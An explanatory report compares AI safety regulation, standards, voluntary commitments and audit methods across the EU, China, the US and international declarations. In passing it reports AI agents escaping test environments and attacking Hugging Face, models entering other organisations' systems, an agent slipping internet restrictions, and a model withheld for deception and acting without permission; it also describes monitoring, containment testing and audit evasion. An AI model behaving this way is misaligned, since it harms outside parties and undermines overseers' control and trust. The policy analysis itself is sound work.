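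Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* separates the requests into two groups. One group covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. Whether a summary exists is one of the easiest things in the Act to check, and the office pursued it early. The office has not yet published a finding that any company's evaluations fell below the state of the art.

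It is not entirely clear how binding these first requests were. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for some AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a false answer. For general-purpose models, the Act also lets the Commission evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient.

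In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that in October the European Commission asked both companies for details because it considered the information they had volunteered insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings, perhaps not until January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

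Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. On this reading, the companies had no duties to the Commission for an unreleased model. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. Hardwareluxx cites experts who think the Act does not apply, and a Commission official who thinks it can apply if the escape affects the EU market.

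Both readings are plausible, and which one is correct matters more than the wording of any measure in the Code. For example, the incident table gives five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. This deadline is easy to verify, but it has no legal force if the Act does not cover the model involved.

The AI Office's capacity also matters because so many of the clauses depend on its judgement. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit. The office also has a secure channel for employees of AI companies to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Their reports could help the office because employees may be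 the only people who know whether a documented test was a serious attempt.

### ETSI's three tiers for AI security

ETSI, another European standards organisation, has used the conventional layers more directly. Its standard EN 304 223 sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. It has 13 principles, each with provisions that use "shall" or "should". A separate technical report, TR 104 128, explains how to implement them. The standard covers security threats, such as stolen models and poisoned training data, rather than safety in general.

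The standard grew out of a code of practice that the British government published in January 2025. The code combines duties and guidance. Developers "shall" have every model tested in a security assessment before they release it to customers. They "should" use independent testers with relevant skills, so a company that relies on its own staff can still conform. ETSI could make independent testing compulsory by changing "should" to "shall", but small developers might then struggle to find or afford testers.

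Another provision in the British code requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A customer can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one in a few seconds. This is an excellent requirement by the ISO/IEC test. But a matching hash only shows that the customer has the model the developer released, and that model may still be dangerous.

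Following EN 304 223 gives companies no presumption of conformity under the AI Act unless the Commission cites the standard for that purpose, though customers and governments can already require it in contracts.

### China's mandatory and recommended standards

In China, the prefix of a national standard shows its legal status. GB standards are mandatory, and companies may not sell products or services that fail to meet them, while GB/T standards are recommended. Drafters use the Chinese equivalents of "shall" and "should" in both kinds, so a recommended standard can consist largely of "shall" clauses. Because the prefix shows legal status separately from the wording of the clauses, the two senses of "binding" are easier to tell apart than in most European documents.

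China's mandatory standard GB 45438-2025, in force since September 2025, requires companies to give AI-generated content a label that people can see or hear, and to put further information in the file's metadata. On an image, the height of a visible label's letters must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shorter side. An inspector can check this with a ruler, without knowing how the model works.

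The labelling rule is less successful at stopping people from mistaking AI images for photographs, because a user can crop out the label or delete the metadata. An inspector can confirm that a service adds labels, but this gives little idea of how many people still make that mistake.

GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended standard in force since November 2025, is more ambitious. It covers the security of generative AI services, including their training data and their answers. It developed out of TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. That document set the numerical test thresholds on which the national standard builds:

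| Test in TC260-003 | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions across 31 listed risks | 2,000 in the bank, 1,000 in the sample | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 in the bank, 300 in the sample | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 in the bank, 300 in the sample | No more than 5% refused |

The third test is a sensible addition. Without it, a company could pass the second by training its model to refuse almost everything.

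These are test requirements with a sample size and a pass mark, and the EU's Code has nothing like them. Anyone with access to the service and the questions can rerun the test, although people might disagree about which answers are acceptable. The standard is less optional than its prefix suggests, because companies that offer such services to the Chinese public generally have to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities, who expect the assessment to follow these documents.

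A pass is weaker evidence than it may seem from the precise numbers. A model that refuses 285 of 300 questions just reaches 95%, but its true refusal rate on such questions could be anywhere from about 92% to 97%. Even a true rate of exactly 95% gives limited protection against a determined user. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a user who asked 14 different questions would have roughly even odds of getting at least one answer. The authorities might tolerate that if the answer were a political insult, but even one answer with instructions for making a nerve agent could be too many.

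The provider also compiles its own bank of questions, so it can choose easy ones within each category or train the model on very similar ones. The 31 risks mainly concern the content of answers, such as discrimination, violations of other people's rights, and material the state considers subversive. A chatbot could pass the whole test without showing how it would behave as an agent with access to a computer network.

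### Where each regime puts its checkable clauses

| Document | Legal status | Easiest clauses to check | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Whether records and incident reports exist | Whether evaluation and risk reduction are good enough |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply | Deadlines, report contents and security controls | Whether methods are state of the art and risks acceptable |
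| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary unless a contract or law refers to it | Security controls and records of testing | How thorough the testing was |
| GB 45438-2025 | Mandatory | The presence and size of labels | Whether labels prevent deception |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but important for registration | Scores on a bank of questions | Whether the questions represent real dangers |

The EU has put broad duties in the statute and most of its checkable detail in a voluntary code. That detail mainly covers documents, deadlines and security. Companies set their own limits for dangerous capabilities, which leaves room for better methods but gives regulators no official number to compare with a limit they want to challenge.

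China has gone further than Europe in setting numerical thresholds for what models write. Its labelling rule is mandatory, and compliance is easy to inspect. The harder tests of a model's answers are in a recommended standard, though the registration process makes that standard hard to ignore. Officials can tell whether a service passed, but the pass marks are suited to common, moderate harms. Neither a 90% pass mark nor a company's own risk tier comes close to showing that a catastrophic failure is rare.

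## How can a voluntary commitment become binding?

In the United States, most of frontier AI developers' commitments began as voluntary promises rather than legal requirements. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies published frontier AI frameworks explaining how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. A framework might promise that the company will restrict access to a model once it can help a novice make a nerve agent. If the company breaks that promise, usually nobody can take it to court, because the company made the promise to the public at large and can withdraw it.

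A voluntary commitment can gain legal force in several ways. A legislature can require companies to keep it, a regulator can treat breaking it as deceiving customers, or a government can make an industry body's voluntary rules compulsory. Of these routes, legislation has gone furthest so far, in California.

### California's law on frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework.

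The Act requires the framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the risks from the company's own use of its models. The Act does not set a threshold or name a test, so the company decides what it will do, and the law then obliges it to do that.

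The framework must address "catastrophic" risks, which the Act limits to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

A company can breach the Act by failing to publish a required document, failing to report a serious incident, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or failing to follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a company's own framework.

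Some violations would be easy to prove. Suppose a company promises in its framework that an outside firm will test every model that reaches the company's threshold for cyberattacks. If it releases such a model without that test, the Attorney General needs only the framework, the internal test results and the release date.

If the company promises in its framework to allow outside testing "where appropriate", the Attorney General has to prove that testing was appropriate in this case, and the company's own experts will probably testify that it was not. If the company promises extra safeguards for models with "advanced hacking skills and long-term autonomy", and then releases a model that is excellent at hacking but loses track of long tasks, it can argue that the promise did not apply. Whether the company is right depends on the meaning of "long-term autonomy", a term it chose itself.

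The maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that has to publish a framework, whereas fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3%. It is also unclear how to count violations. A company that skips a promised test on one model might have committed one violation, or one for each day the model was on sale. For now, a public finding that a company broke its safety promises would probably hurt it more than the fine.

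New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. It differs mainly in reporting and enforcement.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
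| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever they had promised. The final version dropped this ban. Like the other outcome requirements, the ban would have been very hard to verify, but without it neither state sets a minimum level of safety that a company cannot avoid through the wording of its own commitments.

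### "Trust but verify"

The reasoning behind SB 53 is that legislators do not yet know enough to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues for the US think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". If a government acts too early, it may entrench rules that don't work, and if it waits, it may leave people exposed to serious harm.

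SB 53 tries to produce evidence that later laws can use. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims. If several companies report that a safeguard failed in the same way, a later law could require a better one.

This is a sensible way to regulate a technology that few legislators understand, provided that somebody does the checking. The Act gives the state several kinds of documents, including a report on each new model, incident reports, and, normally every three months, summaries of the risks from internal use. But reading a company's summary of a test is a weak form of verification. Singer and colleagues themselves write that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. They also treat some basic questions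 as open, such as how detailed a framework has to be.

One of the report's writers now works at Anthropic, another at the Californian office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers at OpenAI. All three moved after the report, to organisations with a stake in its conclusions. This doesn't make their reasoning wrong, but it is relevant when judging a report that favours trusting companies first.

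### The incentive to promise less

A law that enforces only what a company has promised makes each extra promise a liability. If one company promises 20 days of testing before each release and another promises "appropriate" testing, the first breaks the law by testing a model for 15 days, while the second can test for three and plausibly claim to have complied. The state could fine the first company, even though it tested for longer, and have no case against the second.

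SB 53 has some protection against this. A framework must cover all ten subjects, so a company cannot leave out the difficult ones, and anyone can read and criticise it. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

If a company discovered on Monday that a new model had crossed its threshold, a literal reading of the last rule would let it raise the threshold on Tuesday, release the model on Wednesday, and publish the change the following month. An Attorney General would surely object that the company had failed to comply with the framework that was public on Wednesday, and a court might agree. Even so, the law holds a company only to its current promises.

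A company can also keep two documents. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the Californian law. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and said that policy would reflect its view of best practice and could go beyond or differ from the law. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's own capability thresholds and safeguards.

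Companies have decent reasons to keep a legal document separate from a more ambitious safety policy. Lawyers want the legal document to be stable and narrow, while researchers want to revise the policy whenever they learn something. A company that had to defend every sentence of its policy in court would probably stop publishing its more ambitious ideas. But outsiders may read the ambitious document and assume that the state enforces it.

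The separation between a company's voluntary policy and its SB 53 framework may not hold up legally. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and a voluntary policy could also fit that definition. A company would reply that it had designated a different document as its framework. The state could also invoke the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which applies wherever a company makes them. If a company's voluntary policy claimed that a safeguard was running when the company had switched it off, calling the policy voluntary would not protect the company. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

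### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can easily drop a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its models reached a dangerous level of capability before it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

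Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

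The argument has some force, since one company's pause would not have stopped anyone else. However, every company in a close race can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, nobody pauses. The argument also weakens the commitment when a competitor is close behind, which is when companies are most likely to cut corners. Anthropic's reason for dropping a voluntary promise is therefore a fairly good reason for a rule that binds every developer. Such a rule would not put careful developers at a disadvantage, at least in countries that enforced it.

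The old pledge would also have been hard to enforce if it had been law. Someone would have had to decide whether the safeguards were "adequate", and the original policy left that decision to Anthropic.

### What companies have promised so far

The first route depends on what companies write in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company on each criterion, they published a score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

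Many of the criteria concern the reasoning that a good framework should contain. The company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses a measurable sign that the risk is rising, and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once that sign appears. For example, if a model completes half of a set of hacking tasks, the safeguards must block at least 99% of attempts to misuse it for hacking. The company should also explain why meeting this standard keeps the risk below its stated level, and commit to pausing if it cannot meet the standard.

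No company came close to this. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for the Canadian company Cohere, with a median of 18%. A hypothetical company that matched the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 51%, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling".

| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
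| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

The ceiling is highest for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them. Companies can copy these arrangements from banks or airlines, but most have not. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. These would be among the easiest promises for an outsider to check, so technical uncertainty is a poor reason to leave them out.

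Even the best scores for analysing risks were low, but this is easier to excuse because nobody knows how to do parts of that work well. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure. Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had thought of yet. For loss of control over a model, companies typically described research directions instead of safeguards.

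Stelling and colleagues found that most companies kept their discretion over the biggest decisions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". Several measured the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. If each company may release anything no riskier than what is already on the market, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them. The researchers also found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

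The percentages deserve some caution because the benchmark came from earlier work by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote this study, so the researchers were to some extent marking companies against their own proposal. They scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Different weights would have produced different totals. The score for Anthropic also predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers a wider range of company conduct, with 33 indicators, but in less detail.

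The findings about wording are more reliable than the totals because readers can check them against the frameworks. They also mean that a law like SB 53 currently has little to enforce, since a company whose framework says it "may consider" a pause can comply by considering one.

### Enforcing a public promise as a claim to customers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. It has no statute behind it and no penalties, and Trump described it as "morally binding". The companies promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Listed companies use similar checks on their financial reporting, so that several other people are watching any staff who might hide a problem.

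A voluntary commitment might still have legal consequences under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has long considered a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are behaving reasonably and if it matters to their decisions. The law does not require a company to make safety promises, but a company that breaks a public one may have deceived the people who relied on it.

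The FTC has used this approach for privacy. It accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then letting others see it. Facebook settled in 2012 and accepted an order governing how it handled privacy. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

The order was necessary because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first deceptive claim. A voluntary AI promise would therefore become binding in two steps. The FTC would first have to show that a company had misled customers, for example by advertising an external audit that never took place. The company would then come under an order, and any later breach could be expensive. This process took seven years in the Facebook case.

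The FTC could face several obstacles. A company that broke a promise about its future conduct may say that it meant the promise at the time but later changed its plans. A court might doubt that customers chose a chatbot because of the developer's board committee, although a bank or hospital buying AI services could more easily show that the committee mattered to its decision. A vague promise, such as one of "robust internal controls", is as hard to enforce here as in California. The agency must also be willing to bring the case against companies that signed the accord at the White House.

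FTC enforcement gives companies even more reason to stay silent than SB 53 does. SB 53 at least requires large developers to publish something on ten subjects, while the FTC cannot act against a company that has made no promises. FTC enforcement is most useful against plainly false claims, such as a company saying it ran a test that nobody ran. An auditor or a former employee could supply the evidence.

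### Making a voluntary test compulsory later

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that review of frontier models should become mandatory once its tests had been shown to work. This approach is appealing because a bad test does less damage while it is voluntary. If ten companies try a test for hacking ability and a different harness turns out to double the scores, the people running the test can fix it. If a statute had already made it a condition of sale, companies would have spent months preparing for a flawed test, and the legislature might take years to change the law.

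Someone has to decide when a test is ready to become a binding requirement. At a minimum, two competent laboratories should get similar results from it, a company should not be able to pass by training its model on the questions, and poor scores should correlate to some degree with problems in real use. The last condition is the hardest to meet because there have been few serious incidents to compare the scores with. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, would make even a long record of good scores less informative.

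Companies that take the voluntary tests would also have a reason to say the tests need another year. Unless a staged plan sets a date for making the tests binding, or names an official to decide, it can remain at the voluntary stage indefinitely.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly planned an organisation that could run the voluntary stage. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by The Information that the three companies wanted to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has set out what it could do to a member that broke the rules. The report relied on unnamed sources, and TNW, which published Stan's article, had not verified it.

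The companies based the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires nearly all firms that deal with the public to be members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, has to approve most of FINRA's rule changes and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

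An AI authority without government oversight would have none of this. A company it expelled could keep selling its models and might even save money. According to Stan, the companies originally wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

FINRA's history gives some support to the staged approach. Its predecessor dates from 1939, and until 1983 a brokerage firm could choose not to join, though in later years it then had to accept direct supervision from the Commission. Congress then made membership of such a body compulsory. But the Commission had statutory powers over brokers throughout, so a firm that stayed out still had a regulator. An AI developer that declined to join the proposed authority would mostly have no regulator.

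### Objections to industry-led standards

Companies that write their own rules will tend, out of self-interest, to require what they already do, and may use those rules to argue against stricter laws. Stan reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI. Defenders of self-regulation can reply that developers have most of the relevant knowledge and that a committee without them would write worse tests. This is a good argument for consulting developers but a weaker one for letting them approve the final text, since a standards body can take technical advice from companies and leave the vote to people who do not work for them.

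Antitrust law is another difficulty. US law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and if the three leading developers agreed to delay their next models, they could look much like a cartel limiting supply. Common safety standards are usually lawful, though, especially if the process is open and outsiders can take part. A 2004 US statute reduces the legal risk for standards bodies that work this way, but it does not protect the companies on their committees.

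Courts have punished companies that abused such a process. In 1980, the US National Fire Protection Association was about to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel makers were not immune from antitrust liability, even though many governments routinely adopted the code. The case partly answers the antitrust objection by showing that the law treats rigging a standard differently from setting one. It also shows that self-interest has swayed a standards body in practice.

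Smaller developers object to the expense. If an outside assessment cost $2 million, a company with billions in revenue could easily pay, but a start-up might have to close. The usual response is to exempt smaller companies, as SB 53 partly does. A company below the $500 million revenue threshold does not have to publish a framework, but if it trains a model above the computing threshold, it must still publish a report on the model and report serious incidents. The exemption protects competition but weakens safety somewhat, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. Public funding for small developers' assessments would avoid this conflict, if a government were willing to pay.

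### The Paris call

Declarations of principle are the least binding kind of commitment, though some clauses are more specific than others. On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security with other governments and companies. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to accountability, and to sharing information about incidents. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text, whose verbs show how much each signatory has taken on.

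| Subject | What the signatories undertake | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers "commit to implement" ways to shut down models within their control, including during training | A demonstration of the shutdown |
| Whistleblowers | Governments "commit to offer" secure and confidential channels | Whether a channel exists |
| Evaluation results | Signatories "agree to publish" non-sensitive findings in a standardised format | Whether findings appear, though not what a company left out as sensitive |
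| Outside evaluation | Developers support it where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Very little |
| Removal of safeguards by users | Developers "acknowledge" the risk | Nothing |

The clause on outside evaluation also says that the developers' support should be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already allowed a little outside testing could probably comply without changing anything. The shutdown clause is more substantial, because it is close to a containment requirement and covers training and internal use, where the models that escaped in the summer of 2026 had been running.

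The signatories also commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised. Where no authority has recognised a standard for frontier models, this commitment does not yet require anything. That could change if a government recognised a standard and then held the companies to their commitment.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the call lacked enforcement power. The call has no penalties and no body to decide whether a signatory has complied. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

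Published lists of the declaration's signatories differ. The Government.nl page names nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies (adding Japan's Sakana AI) and four civil society organisations, including SaferAI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration remains open to new endorsements.

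The published texts differ as well. In the Dutch copy and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian copy omits "verification" from the same sentence. The Canadian copy may just be an earlier draft, but knowing which version the signatories signed would help anyone who wants to hold them to it.

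BetaKit reported that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris call. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI are on either list for the call.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The ten Dumfries House Principles are more general still. King Charles III brought AI executives together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran confidential discussions on a common text, which it published on 4 December. Under the principles, according to the Associated Press, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and must serve humanity and the environment. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) also lists "prudence at the frontier is common sense" among them.

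The Dumfries House Principles on AI are too general to check by themselves. The same is true of the top tier of the nuclear standards, but that tier has requirements beneath it and the Dumfries House Principles have none. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

A few of the document's passages are specific enough to form the basis of binding rules. It says that decisions to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty, must remain real human decisions rather than ceremonial approvals. It also calls for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, AI that replicates itself, and attacks on critical systems. A government could make the first of these binding by requiring that a named person review the evidence and have the power to refuse. An inspector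 could then check how often that person refused.

Participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed to the principles, and LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* reported that leading firms had "agreed" them. But Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that none had formally signed, and that royal sources cited the companies' part in the drafting and their attendance at the launch as evidence of voluntary support. A company that later ignored the principles could accurately say that it had only helped draft them and attended the launch.

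The principles may matter more as a starting point for negotiation. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to reach a global agreement on AI. The Associated Press reports that he hopes leaders will ratify it in Manchester in November 2027. If they do, countries will still need to pass national laws before inspectors can enforce any of it against developers.

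## What can an outside assessor verify?

A safety commitment can come from a statute, a contract or a public promise, but in each case somebody has to check whether the developer has kept it. How much an outside assessor can verify depends mostly on what the commitment is about.

OpenAI, for example, expanded its monitoring of its models after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Automated systems inspect what the models do in training and testing, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

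### From the easiest check to the hardest

An assessor can most easily check that a rule like this exists. This requires only a copy of the document, its date and proof that someone with authority approved it. But a developer could pass this check without following the rule.

To check that staff follow the rule, an assessor needs the alert log, staff response times, and interviews with the people on duty. If staff missed the deadline for 2% of alerts, a random sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including a miss. But the log lists only the concerns that the monitors noticed, so a developer with poor monitors could have a perfect record. An assessor could address this by staging harmless imitation breaches without warning the staff and timing the response. Even with perfect compliance, an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, and a fast agent can do a lot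 in that time.

To check that containment works, an outside assessor needs access to the network settings and permission to attack the system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes tests in which teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the live internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. An outside team could do the same with its own models and methods. A breach would show that the containment had failed, but finding none would tell the assessor only about the routes the team tried. OpenAI announced stronger isolation and continuous security testing in August 2026, but in September an agent still got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A developer could also show the assessor its best-protected computers and run its riskiest work on others.

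Reproducing a test result is harder because the assessor needs the exact version of the model, the same harness and scoring rules, and enough computing power. The assessor also has to allow for chance. For example, a developer might report 20 failures in 1,000 runs and the assessor might find 30 in another 1,000. Identical tests with independent runs would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time. Even a score that the assessor reproduces may be uninformative, because the developer could have chosen a test that its model does well on or trained the model on similar questions.

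Nobody can currently verify that a frontier model will behave safely in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using a model built for long tasks ran into new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had learned, and restored limited access. An outside assessor with less time and access than OpenAI would probably have missed these failures too. A developer can therefore honestly pass every known test and still release a dangerous model.

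Behavioural tests are more useful for showing that a model is not ready than for showing that it is. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results in internal tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and would proceed with tasks without asking permission. An assessor with access to the model could confirm findings like these from a modest number of documented cases.

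### Turning a legal duty into checks

Laws rarely specify which of these checks an assessor should make. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) tries to specify them for the Act's rules on high-risk systems. It groups the duties into 11 requirements, divides those into 48 sub-requirements, and matches them with 66 verification activities. Each activity is either a "control", which examines the organisation's processes and documents, or a "test", which measures how the system behaves.

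Article 15 of the Act, for example, requires a high-risk system to be robust. One sub-requirement is robustness to attacks, and the matching activity is red teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the system. Buscemi and colleagues applied this to a system at the Swedish lorry maker Scania that monitors a vehicle's internal network for cyberattacks. Its developers had tested it with synthetic attacks, including manipulated messages in the protocol that synchronises the network's clocks. An assessor could ask for the list of attacks, rerun some, and trace the results back to Article 15.

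The mapping shows the assessor where to look but doesn't define an acceptable result. It sets no minimum number of attacks, no required skill level for the attackers, and no share of attacks that the system must detect. Of the 66 activities, 53 are controls and only 13 are tests. Even under the red-teaming entry, which counts as a test, the assessor examines whether adversarial testing takes place.

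Buscemi and colleagues do not claim that the mapping is complete, and they expect particular industries to add their own measurements. The Scania example includes both finished work and work the team still ought to do, such as adding a fallback mode, so it shows how to organise an assessment but does not report the results of a completed one. Listing plausible attacks is feasible for Scania's detector because it has a single job and a known kind of input. For a frontier model, the same entry would cover attacks on everything the model can do.

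### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with deep access to confidential information verify developers' claims about safety and security and compare their practices with relevant standards. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and harms that emerge from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

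They want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of its developer. A company's public chatbot may be well protected while a research model with fewer safeguards runs internally. The company may change a filter or add a tool the week after the audit. A model that is safe in conversation may become unsafe when other software chains its actions together. Securing the public service also doesn't protect the model's weights if they sit on a poorly protected server. The incidents at OpenAI in 2026 support this wide scope, because the agents escaped during testing and training rather than from a product on sale.

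Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The dates in the table are their forecasts from January 2026, and they call their cost estimates highly uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What auditors could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, hidden models, any deliberate concealment | Now |
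| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, and the right to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring or hardware, collusion | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
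| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records across all computers, unannounced inspections, several audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

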